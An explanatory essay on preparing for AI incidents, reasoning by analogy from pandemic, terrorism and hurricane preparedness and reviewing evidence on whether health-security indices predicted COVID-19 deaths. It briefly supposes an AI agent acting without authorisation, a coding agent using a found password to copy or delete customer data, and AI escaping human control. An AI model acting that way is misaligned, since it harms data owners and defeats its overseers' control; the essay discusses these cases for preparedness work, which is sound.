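# Preparing for AI incidents when the kind is foreseeable but the circumstances are not

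## What does it mean to foresee the kind of an incident but not its circumstances?

Emergency preparedness is the work that governments, companies and other organisations do before an emergency so that they can cope with it. It depends on foresight, which is usually partial. Public health experts, for example, warned of a pandemic for years but could not have said that it would be COVID-19. They knew the kind of event (its general type) but not its circumstances (when and where it would begin, how it would unfold and whom it would hit).

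Artificial intelligence poses the same problem. Developers, regulators and security teams can already list many of the ways AI systems cause harm, but they cannot predict which model, weakness and user an incident will involve, or when it will happen. They have to prepare without knowing those details.

### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use, misuse or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Examples range from a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

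The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a narrower official definition that requires actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: injury or harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of legal duties protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, such as a near miss, is an "AI hazard". The most severe category, "AI disaster", covers events that disrupt a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The distinction between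 incidents and hazards matters less for preparing for harms than for counting them, because a near miss can expose the same weakness as an accident.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, instead divides incidents by the role the AI system plays. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", the system is the target, as when an attacker steals the model or corrupts its training data. In an "AI-induced incident", the system is the source of the harm, because someone misuses it or it malfunctions. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance to address attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

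Many of these kinds recur. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts press reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety, privacy and health. This is some evidence that the next incident will be of the same kind as earlier ones, though only for the kinds that journalists notice.

### Three degrees of foresight

A house fire is a routine emergency. The fire service does not know which house will burn, so here too the circumstances are unknown. But its crews have put out many fires, and the missing details rarely change what they have to do.

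COVID-19 was foreseen only in kind. Here the missing details did matter, because how the virus spread and whom it endangered most determined which measures were worth taking.

The remaining case, an event that nobody had conceived of, is hard to illustrate, partly for a logical reason. AGCI's *Anticipating Global Change Surprises* points out that on a strict definition nobody can anticipate a surprise, since anticipating it would already imply some knowledge of it. Events later labelled surprises usually turn out to have been knowable in some way. The 1995 attack in which the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway is a near example, though sarin was a known weapon. Howitt (2012), in *Catastrophic Disasters*, cites the attack to show how hard it is for people to see novelty when they do not know what to look for. Howitt adds that an event may be new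 to the organisation that has to respond without being new to the world. An event that "nobody had conceived of" therefore tends to be one that nobody responsible for responding had conceived of.

Some AI risks fall between the last two cases. Researchers have described in detail how an AI system might escape human control, but they disagree about how likely that is and what would follow. Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the outcomes or their probabilities. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, respond by asking only that a threat be plausible before a government prepares for it. This standard admits more threats than any government could plan for in detail.

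### How broadly to describe the kind

Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. The forecast "There will be a pandemic" is very likely to be right, but it is little help to a health ministry deciding what to buy. Cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water and influenza through the air, so clean water helps against cholera and masks help against influenza. The forecast "A respiratory virus will cause a pandemic" is more likely to be wrong, but it is much more useful to the ministry because it gives a reason to stock masks.

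The attacks of 11 September 2001 can be set out at three levels of detail, using facts that the management scholar Bazerman, in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), collected:

- **Terrorists will attack the United States.** This was hardly a forecast by 2001, since terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. It supports spending on intelligence and emergency services, but it does not single out aviation.
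- **Hijackers will use an aircraft as a weapon.** The US government had grounds for expecting this too. In 1994 hijackers had tried to turn an Air France plane into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 officials learned of a plot to hijack eleven airliners and to crash a light plane full of explosives into the headquarters of the CIA. This description points to particular measures: stricter screening at airports, better training and pay for the screeners, and a ban on small knives.
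- **Hijackers will seize four airliners on 11 September and attack New York and Washington.** This would have told officials which morning to ground the planes. Nobody in government knew it, and Bazerman accepts that arguably nobody could have.

The middle description is the useful one. Officials could have held it in advance, and it was narrow enough to act on.

Liability for negligence depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, so English courts faced the same problem in a case about a rotten boat. According to the Law Gazette's *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, a council left the boat on its land for more than two years. Two boys of 14 and 13 propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on one of them and injured his spine. In *Regina v London Borough of Sutton, ex parte Jolley* (1998), the Court of Appeal described the accident narrowly, as one caused by boys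 working under a propped-up boat, and found it unforeseeable. The House of Lords reversed the decision in 2000. As ScotWays' *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* explains, the council had conceded that it should have removed the boat anyway, because children might fall through the planking, and the Lords extended its duty to cover the more serious accident.

Towing the boat away would have prevented both accidents. This suggests that, as a working rule, a kind of incident is about the right breadth when one measure is useful against most of the events in it. Planners, unlike judges, must choose that breadth before they know what will happen. They might forecast that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) will at some point act without authorisation. That forecast justifies keeping a way to stop the agent, but it is too broad to help them decide where to put the alarms.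 A forecast that a coding agent will use a password it finds to copy customer data is specific enough for that, but it doesn't cover an agent that deletes the data instead.

### Routine emergencies and crises

Arnold Howitt and Herman "Dutch" Leonard, who study crisis leadership at Harvard, classify emergencies by their novelty to the people who respond. Their "routine" emergencies need not be small. As LoBianco explains in an account of their work, a large hurricane or a disease outbreak is routine if responders have met enough like it to have trained staff, stockpiles and tested plans. A crisis contains significant novelty, which can come from three sources:

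- **Scale.** American agencies fight thousands of wildfires a year, but the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 far exceeded the people and equipment that they had planned for.
- **An unprecedented hazard.** Howitt and Leonard place COVID-19 here. Health authorities at first mistook it for a more familiar sort of outbreak.
- **Combination.** In Japan in 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami led to a nuclear accident at Fukushima.

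Routine emergencies and crises call for different behaviour. In a routine emergency, experienced commanders recognise the type, choose the plan that fits and adjust it. In a crisis, no one is expert in the whole problem and the prepared actions may be useless or harmful, so leaders have to consult widely, improvise and correct themselves. Howitt recommends a flat, consultative structure for diagnosis and decisions and a more hierarchical one for carrying them out. According to LoBianco, the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had to coordinate officials in five states and about 50 federal agencies, including the State Department in case oil reached Cuba.

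*Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises* (Howitt, Leonard and Giles, 2017) treats the two types as ends of a spectrum. How well an event was foreseen does not fully determine where it falls on that spectrum. People knew that Los Angeles could burn, but the size of the fires made them a crisis. An event foreseen only in kind may still be routine if standard procedures work despite the surprising details. An organisation that has never dealt with an AI incident is in a weaker position, because even a common type of failure will be new to its staff.

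### Predictable surprises

Bazerman and the management scholar Michael Watkins use the term "predictable surprises" for events that catch an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate them. Bazerman counts the 2001 attacks and the collapse of the energy company Enron among them. He blames cognitive, organisational and political causes. The cognitive causes are that people are too optimistic, judge their own responsibility leniently, discount the future, cling to the status quo and resist paying to prevent a problem they have not experienced. The Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014) reports his view that leaders may also deliberately ignore warning signs for financial or political convenience.

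Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is a clearer case than either. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing described the disaster as "long predicted" and "imminent for days". In 2006 testimony printed in *Senate Hearing 109-863*, Leonard argued that the country had been on notice since at least the day after the 2001 attacks, and that Hurricane Andrew had given a warning in 1992. He used policing as an example of the result. Local, state and federal forces in New Orleans set up a unified command eight days after landfall, and Leonard thought they should have done so about two days before landfall.

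In a predictable surprise, leaders knew enough to justify a precaution that they failed to take. Bazerman grants that the details are still uncertain in such cases, so that uncertainty doesn't distinguish them from events whose details nobody could have known. Suppose an AI developer knows that users keep finding ways around its model's safeguards, but has never arranged for anyone to be able to switch the model off. If a serious misuse follows, the developer has neglected a known danger. Suppose another developer has made that arrangement and tests its safeguards regularly, but a user defeats them with a trick unlike any that the testers had tried. That developer lacked a detail, and more diligence might not have supplied it.

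The two failures need different remedies. An institution that ignores its forecasts gains little from better ones; it needs someone with the money, the authority and a reason to act. West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises Watkins and Bazerman's advice as recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Before Katrina, officials had largely recognised the threat but had not mobilised against it. When the details can't be predicted, an institution needs a capability that works without them.

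One event can involve both failures. Before the September 11 attacks, the weakness of airport screening was known and neglected, while the targets and the date were unknown. Hindsight can also make an event look more foreseeable than it was, since after almost any disaster someone can find a memo that seems to have predicted it. A fairer test is whether someone had recommended the missing precaution in writing before the event. Bazerman's argument largely meets this test on airport security, because official reports had already documented the lax screening and poor training. It is less convincing as a claim that the government had all the information it needed, since officials had to weigh those warnings against many others that came to nothing.

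### Three levels of preparation

Institutions can prepare at three levels, each based on fewer assumptions about the event than the one before. A scenario-specific plan assigns actions for a particular set of circumstances. A kind-level capability is useful against most events of one kind. For example, a vaccine platform is a method that manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus, so it is useful against many infectious diseases. Generic response capacity is the people, authority, communications, spare resources and routines that help in almost any emergency.

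One scenario in Wasil and colleagues shows how the levels fit together. Users get round the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop a biological weapon. A scenario-specific plan would name the agency that contacts the developer and the trigger for doing so. Wasil and colleagues recommend such plans and regular drills, but warn that reality never conforms perfectly to a scenario. A kind-level capability would be the power to suspend the model, which works however users got round the safeguards. Even that depends on one circumstance, because nobody can recall every copy if the developer has let people download the model. Generic capacity would include officials who can reach each other at night and have the authority to decide.

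In his Senate testimony, Leonard divided general readiness into four parts: capabilities, a structure that can grow with the event, trained and practised people, and arrangements for coordination. He judged that the United States had most of the capabilities before Katrina but lacked the other three parts.

The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. The US government's AI Action Plan, as Raunak and Cihon quote it, mentions "fly-away kits", which are sets of equipment that incident response teams take to the scene. Adding tools for examining an AI model to a kit of satellite phones would change it from a generic capability to a kind-level one.

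Transfer, the degree to which preparing for one set of circumstances helps in another, is what matters at every level. Howitt reports that measures governments took because of SARS and bird flu "greatly helped" with the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, though he gives no figures for the effect. He calls such preparation valuable but insufficient, and recommends that planners build capabilities as well as plan for particular threats. Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes (2020) argue in *Novel Risks* that routine risk management often prevents companies from recognising a new sort of risk, which would mean that a good set of plans can do harm.

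### The stages of response

Incident response has five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. For an AI incident, preparing means deciding who may suspend a model and rehearsing the suspension. Detecting means noticing that something is wrong and working out what. Responding means limiting the harm, for instance by cutting off an agent's access to other systems. Recovering means restoring the service and repairing the damage where possible. Reporting means informing the authorities, the people affected and others who run similar systems, and it often has to begin during the response.

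FEMA's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101*, the US emergency agency's manual for planners, divides the work differently, into prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. This puts more emphasis on reducing the danger beforehand. NIST already has a life cycle for cybersecurity incidents, but Raunak and Cihon leave open whether it is sufficient for AI.

An incident can be hard to detect when its circumstances are unfamiliar. Howitt distinguishes sudden crises, such as the Japanese earthquake, from "emergent" ones, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which at first look like an ordinary fault. It is hard to tell where normal variation ends. The first people on the scene are there because they are good at routine emergencies, and they may explain away whatever doesn't fit and keep using methods that have worked before. An AI incident can easily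 begin this way, with an odd log entry or a user complaint, and the staff who see it first will probably treat it as a bug.

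## Did pandemic preparedness rankings predict how countries fared with COVID-19?

COVID-19 tested how well countries had prepared for an event foreseen only in kind. Unusually, the results could be checked against readiness scores that three organisations had published for 195 countries in October 2019, shortly before the pandemic began. If general preparation helps against an unfamiliar virus, countries with high scores should have lost fewer people.

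In the first year of the pandemic, countries ranked as better prepared seemed to have lost more people to COVID-19. Much of this apparent difference came from how countries count deaths and how old their populations are. One research team corrected for both and found that better-prepared countries had fewer deaths. But the link is only moderately strong, disappears with other estimates of the death toll, and owes more to how well a country is governed than to its emergency plans.

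### What the rankings measured

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (a think tank in Washington), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit (a research company) produced the Global Health Security Index. According to *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues, 2021), analysts answered 140 questions about each country, using only publicly accessible information. They combined the answers into 85 subindicators, then 34 indicators, then six categories. The categories are preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers conditions such as political stability, government effectiveness and infrastructure quality.

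According to *Casualties of preparedness* (Mahajan, 2021), the six categories carry roughly equal weight in the final score. Many of the questions are yes-or-no, such as whether the country sent an international body its annual report on human cases of diseases caught from animals.

The United States ranked first on the Global Health Security Index with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, followed by the Netherlands, Australia and Canada. New Zealand was 35th with 54.0 and Vietnam 50th with 49.1. The average was 40.2, and the compilers concluded that no country was fully prepared. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the category scores for 36 countries, and they look odd in hindsight. The US had the world's best score for early detection, 98.2, and the UK had the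 best for rapid response, 91.9, although its government had planned mainly for influenza. On risk environment, the US ranked only 19th and the UK 26th.

The World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners developed the Joint External Evaluation after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 to check whether a country has the capacities for detecting and reporting outbreaks that the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among WHO's members, require. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a voluntary assessment, validated by outsiders, of 19 technical areas. WHO meant it to give each country a baseline for measuring its own progress, not to compare countries. Analysts compare them anyway, by averaging the 19 areas into a single score out of 100. Canada scored highest,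 with 93, and the mean for the 96 countries assessed was 54.

Haider and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the two measures, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no linear relationship and −1 is a perfect inverse. Testing one measure therefore largely tests the other.

### The early comparisons

If preparedness saves lives, countries with higher preparedness scores should have fewer deaths. Abbey and colleagues compared 36 OECD countries as of 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of recorded cases that had recovered, and averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first, followed by Australia and South Korea. The US came 32nd, the UK 35th and the Netherlands last. The correlation between this performance ranking and the preparedness index ranking was −0.41 (p = 0.013, so chance alone would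 rarely produce one this strong). Both rankings put the best country first, so the negative correlation means that countries ranked as better prepared tended to do worse.

The recovery figures weaken this study. It reports recovery rates of 124% for New Zealand and 0.45% for the UK, and neither can be right. It also compares countries on a single day in May, when they were at different points in their first waves.

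But studies of deaths alone pointed the same way. In Haider and colleagues' data, deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 had a correlation of 0.31 with the index and 0.37 with the Joint External Evaluation. *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of 0.35 for the index in October 2020. A 2020 analysis in Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, counted deaths in the fifty days after each country's first death. Countries with higher scores had higher death rates, even when the analysis adjusted for age. WHO's own interim assessment in April 2021 found no correlation between evaluation scores and COVID-19 outcomes in 100 countries, according to *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a later study in *The Lancet*. The evaluation had looked more useful before the pandemic. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable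 disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies in which higher scores went with fewer deaths from communicable diseases.

Haider and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted how soon a country noticed its first case, which is closer to what the scores are about. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases imported from China. The volume of air travel from the affected Chinese cities explained most of the differences in timing, and the preparedness scores added very little. But the comparison included only countries that had found a case, so it can't be used to identify countries that had missed theirs.

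One early study did find an advantage for the better prepared. Duong, King and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening national capacities for pandemic preparedness*, followed 195 countries week by week for up to 12 weeks after each one's first reported case. They sorted the countries into low, middle and high scorers and controlled for region, income, age structure and population. Countries with higher index scores reported fewer cases and deaths, but only during the first eight weeks. The advantage was also limited to countries with fewer than 69.4 million people, which excludes the 20 most populous. The reports that governments make to WHO on their own capacities showed a similar eight-week advantage. (Duong and colleagues left out the Joint External Evaluation because more than half of its data were missing.)

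Duong and colleagues suggest that staff, infrastructure and policies already in place protect a country in the opening weeks, after which factors outside the indices, such as trust in government, matter more. That is plausible, but their method may have produced part of the effect. They count time from each country's first reported case, so a country that detects the virus while it is still rare will record few cases for several weeks, whereas one that detects it late starts counting in the middle of an outbreak. They acknowledge that many of the dates of first cases later proved wrong.

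Other results depend on the date. Goldschmidt's *The Global Health Security Index* (2022) compared index scores with death rates in the major EU countries and the UK. Higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) and with lower death rates by July 2021 (−0.55), with no correlation at the end of 2020. Duong and colleagues found the reverse, an early advantage that faded. The two findings may be compatible, since Goldschmidt covers a small group of European countries over a much longer period, but data from any one month are weak evidence. Within the United States, Boyce's *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (2023) found that results also varied by period. States with higher scores on two preparedness indices reported more COVID-19 deaths in the first of three periods in 2020. In the second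 period, a higher score on one of the indices went with lower excess mortality. Boyce found no other significant relationship.

Rose and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisations behind the index, took a longer view. They used excess mortality, the number of deaths above what a country would have expected without the pandemic, at four points between 100 and 500 days after the first case. Depending on the date, they had data for 112 to 128 countries. The strongest predictors of low mortality came from outside the index:

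- Island countries had 51 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than other countries at 100 days and 121 fewer at 500 days.
- Each additional point on a 100-point scale of how clean people perceive their public sector to be went with 1.9 fewer deaths per 100,000 at 100 days and 3.7 fewer at 500.
- Countries with more social cohesion had fewer excess deaths at all four points.
- Countries that had dealt with SARS or MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, did significantly better up to day 300. By day 500 the difference had almost gone, which Rose and colleagues interpret as other countries catching up.

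Countries that scored higher for exercising their response plans had slightly more excess deaths, which is awkward for anyone who recommends drills. Rose and colleagues blame the scoring. Their explanation has some merit, because a country could get only 0, 50 or 100 for exercises, and 73% got 0, so the score barely distinguished between countries.

### Correcting for missing deaths and for age

One bias in comparisons that used reported deaths is that countries with good laboratories and reliable death registers record more of their COVID-19 deaths, so preparedness itself makes the toll look worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that the relationship reverses after adjusting for the completeness of each country's data. After that adjustment, a 10% higher index score was associated with a 13.5% lower infection rate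 at 100 days.

Age also biases the comparison, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and the countries at the top of the index tend to be rich and have many old people. In Haider and colleagues' analysis, each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate. Once they included age, neither preparedness score was a significant predictor.

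Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, dealt with both problems in 183 countries. They took estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. To adjust for age they calculated a comparative mortality ratio (CMR) for each country *c*:

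$$\mathrm{CMR}_c = \frac{D_c}{\sum_i u_i \, p_{i,c}}$$

Here $D_c$ is the country's excess deaths, $u_i$ is the COVID-19 death rate in age group $i$ in the United States, and $p_{i,c}$ is the number of people in that age group in country $c$. The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the US rate for their age. A ratio above 1 means the country had more excess deaths than that.

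An example with invented numbers shows what the adjustment does. Suppose that COVID-19 killed 1 in every 1,000 Americans under 65 and 10 in every 1,000 aged 65 or over. Two countries each have 10 million people and 19,000 excess deaths, so their crude death rates are identical. The younger country has 1 million people aged 65 or over. At American rates, it would have had 9,000 deaths among people under 65 and 10,000 among the rest, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 19,000 / 19,000 = 1. The older country has 2 million people aged 65 or over. At American rates, it would have had 8,000 + 20,000 = 28,000 deaths, so its ratio is 19,000 / 28,000, or about 0.68. Adjusted for age, the older country did considerably better.

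The actual ratios ranged from −0.33, in a country with fewer deaths than in normal times, to 14.3. The choice of the US as the reference country made almost no difference. When Ledesma and colleagues used any of 21 other countries instead, the new ratios correlated with the original ones at 0.98 or higher. However, all 22 countries with suitable data are in Europe, North America or north-east Asia, and the risk of death may rise less steeply with age in poorer countries.

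The index's correlation with excess mortality was 0.11 before adjusting for age, which was not statistically significant, and −0.39 afterwards (p < 0.0001). Both correlations use excess deaths, so the change comes entirely from the age adjustment. A correlation of −0.39 means the index accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries in the age-adjusted mortality ratio. With national income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

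The parts of the index did not contribute equally. These are some of their correlations with the mortality ratio:

| What the index scored | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | < 0.0001 |
| Adequacy of infrastructure | −0.52 | < 0.0001 |
| Capacity of clinics, hospitals and care centres | −0.41 | < 0.0001 |
| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.40 | < 0.0001 |
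| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | < 0.0001 |
| National public health emergency plan | −0.23 | 0.003 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 | 0.73 |

The items near the top describe how well a country functions in ordinary times, while those at the bottom are what most people mean by emergency preparedness. Controlling for income widens the gap between them. Government effectiveness is still clearly associated with lower mortality, but the estimate for the national plan is no longer distinguishable from zero.

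Having a plan appears to have done little to separate the countries that coped from those that did not. This does not show that plans and exercises are useless, because the index recorded whether a country had them, not how good they were, and its scoring of exercises was too coarse to reveal anything but a large effect.

The United States, for example, led the index, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had a lower mortality ratio. It ranked 30th of the 57 on risk environment. Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, which had some of the lowest mortality ratios, were all in the top 20 on risk environment.

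### Does the corrected result hold up?

Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index in their main analysis. By then governments had been fighting the pandemic for a year or more, so a good response might have led to a high score rather than resulted from it. They repeated the analysis with the 2019 edition, which predates the pandemic, and report that the results were "nearly identical", which largely resolves this concern.

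Three of the study's eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index, and two at the Gates Foundation, which helped to pay for it. They declared no competing interests. The affiliations are a reason to examine their choices closely but not to dismiss the result, because their data are public and they published the check that went against it.

The result depended most on the source of the death estimates. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's figures with those of WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. After adjustment for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.07 higher on WHO's figures and 0.01 higher on *The Economist*'s, and neither difference was statistically significant. Only the risk-environment category was still associated with lower mortality.

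The three sources disagree so much because almost all countries in sub-Saharan Africa, and many in Asia, lack the records needed to measure excess deaths directly, so all three groups estimate them with statistical models. For countries that scored below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths, and they cite a study in Zambia that tested bodies and found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. They may be right about the undercounting, but their favourable result still depends on modelled deaths in the low-scoring countries, which strongly influence the correlation. If the model predicts deaths from national characteristics that resemble what the index measures, some of the correlation could be a product of the model itself.

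*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids modelled deaths by studying only 59 countries with unbroken monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. It divides each country's excess deaths by the deaths expected from its pre-pandemic trend, which roughly adjusts for age because an older population has more expected deaths. Across all 59 countries, higher index scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was very weak from 2022 to 2024.

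Jang and colleagues then separated the advanced economies from the emerging ones. Within each group the relationship weakened, and in most years it was not significant. The index had mainly separated richer countries, which averaged 58 points, from poorer ones, which averaged 47. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves small samples, so they could have missed a modest effect, and their sample contains few poor countries. Even so, on this evidence, scoring higher than neighbouring countries hardly predicts having fewer deaths than they do, which is the comparison a health minister would want.

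### What the rankings left out

Better death counts explain why the early studies had the sign wrong. They don't explain why the corrected relationship is so loose, or why the US and the UK did worse than their scores implied. Baum and colleagues offer ten reasons:

1. The compilers scored countries one at a time and took little account of geography or international links. Islands could close their borders, while major air hubs faced a higher risk of infection.
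2. The experts who advised them favoured the concerns of rich countries, such as biosafety.
3. They did not adequately assess whether a health system was public, universal and properly funded.
4. They overlooked political leadership.
5. A standard set of measures misses each country's context, such as how far it centralises power.
6. National wealth is a limited guide. Vietnam and Rwanda did well with little money.
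7. The compilers did not examine inequality within countries, although poor people and minorities often suffered most.
8. They ignored social security. People without sick leave find it hard to stay at home.
9. They did not assess civil society, such as the community networks that supported people in Cape Town through lockdown.
10. They measured whether a country had a capacity and not whether it would use it.

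Baum and colleagues drew up this list after seeing the results, and they support it with examples rather than a test. They credit centralised government for the successes of New Zealand and Vietnam, but Australia is a federation and also had one of the lowest mortality ratios. Inequality, which the 2021 edition of the index does score, correlated only weakly with the ratio (−0.17). Rose and colleagues' figures on islands, corruption and social cohesion support the points about geography and politics more firmly.

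The gap between having a capacity and using it matters most for anyone planning ahead. The US had the best detection score in the world, yet Ledesma and colleagues report that institutional rules delayed the deployment of diagnostic tests early in the pandemic. Baum and colleagues report that political intervention stopped the country's disease control agency from applying its own epidemiology. In Watkins and Bazerman's terms, this was a failure to mobilise. The index's producers concede in *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic* that having capacities does not automatically lead to their use.

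Averaging makes the problem worse because excellent laboratories can offset weak coordination in a composite score. In an outbreak, even an excellent laboratory is no help if nobody is allowed to test the sample. Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2021) argue in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* that the inverted results count against using such an index to manage an imminent crisis.

Mahajan argues that no extra indicators would have repaired the index. The index rests on the assumption that the main danger is a new infection crossing a border, and that laboratories, stockpiles and reporting systems are the defence. By Mahajan's count, more than half of the indicators concern reporting, publishing or communicating, so a government can raise its score by making its preparations visible. Mahajan calls this "performative visibility" and expects governments to invest in whatever earns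 points. A universal template also leaves no room for local priorities or for how a society learns and adapts during a crisis.

The later evidence supports part of this critique. Plans and exercises, which are easy to display, correlated weakly with mortality, while the condition of the government and the society correlated strongly. But the best predictor in the table, government effectiveness, is a standard measure that the compilers applied to every country, so comparison on a common scale can work. The harder problem may be that nobody can add government effectiveness to a country the way they can add a laboratory.

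### Were the rankings ever meant to predict?

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, question the critics' decision to judge these measures by whether they predicted deaths, since they were not designed to do so. Governments' own reports to WHO are meant to hold them to their legal obligations, and the Joint External Evaluation helps a country find gaps in its preparedness and persuade donors to fill them. The capacities these assessments record are "necessary, but not sufficient". Leadership and trust matter too, but countries cannot hold one another to account for having good leaders. Stoto and colleagues also doubt that the death toll on one date can measure success in a pandemic that lasted years, changed repeatedly and did economic as well as medical damage.

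Rose and colleagues make a similar case by comparing the index to a building inspection. An inspector can check that a building has working fire alarms and has practised evacuation, but can't know whether the occupants will leave when the alarms sound. The alarms are still worth having. New Zealand's mediocre score may have been more useful to it than a high one. According to media reports that Rose and colleagues cite, its government designed a COVID-19 strategy that avoided putting pressure on the weaknesses the index had identified.

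This defence is reasonable, but its supporters do not always keep to it. Ledesma and colleagues write that the index was never a predictive model, but in the same conclusion they say that building these capacities "will be effective" against infectious disease. That is a prediction, and a correlation across countries can't establish it. A government that spends money to raise its score needs some reason to think the score is related to the harm it wants to prevent. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international handling of COVID-19, took this view and called for a fundamental reassessment that would tie measurement to how institutions perform under real stress, including where coordination and decisions may break down.

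The claim that the capacities are necessary is also open to doubt. Vietnam ranked 50th on the index and 59th on the Joint External Evaluation, but according to the analysis in Think Global Health, its early success suggested that a high rank was unnecessary. But Vietnam may have had capacities that the scores missed, and some countries built theirs during the pandemic. Rose and colleagues found that having completed an external assessment was associated with lower mortality at 100 days but made little difference later, which they attributed to other countries finding and fixing their weaknesses during the pandemic. To find out whether a particular capacity saves lives, researchers would have to follow countries as they acquire it, but almost all studies so far compare countries that already differ in wealth, geography and government.

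## When does a plan for one scenario help, and when does it mislead?

In the rankings, having a national emergency plan did little to set one country apart from another. What the plan is for, and whether anyone can carry it out, may matter more. Britain, South Korea and Louisiana each prepared in detail for a particular emergency and then faced a similar one. Britain had prepared for influenza, and South Korea for another outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, when a different coronavirus reached both countries. Louisiana and the federal government rehearsed their response to a hurricane flooding New Orleans 13 months before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. Louisiana's scenario was the most accurate of the three, yet the response to Katrina was a notorious failure.

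### What only a specific plan can do

Generic capacity gives a government capable people and the means to direct them, but some preparations cannot be made until someone has said what the emergency will be.

Planning for one scenario can help by making people face hard decisions early. In October 2016, the UK government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Participants had to consider mass burials and "population triage" (rationing hospital care when demand far exceeds supply). Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the report on the exercise, notes that both measures raised moral questions and that participants had little idea how the public would react. Health officials later wrote briefing papers on triage, and the health ministry set up an ethics group. Without a scenario, they would probably have first faced the question of triage when hospitals were already full.

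New legal powers also take time to prepare, because officials must first work out which existing rules will get in the way. After Cygnus, they drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill that relaxed the rules they expected to be obstacles. According to a government review published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), this draft was the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in four sitting days (Institute for Government, *Coronavirus Act 2020*).

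Some goods will be in demand everywhere at once. The National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) calculates that between February and July 2020 the health ministry spent £12.5 billion on protective equipment that would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. Respirator masks cost 166% more than in 2019 and body bags 1,310% more. The £10 billion difference is a rough measure of the extra cost of buying during an emergency, although no government would have stockpiled all 32 billion items beforehand.

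A plan can also save time on research. The UK had "sleeping contracts", under which researchers designed a study in advance so they could start it when an outbreak began. From 2009 to January 2020, the government committed only about £3.8 million to nine of them.

All these preparations rest on a guess about the circumstances, but a wrong guess matters more for some than for others. A contract to survey the public by telephone works for almost any disease, while a stockpile of influenza drugs helps only if the drugs work against the virus that appears.

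### Britain's plan for influenza

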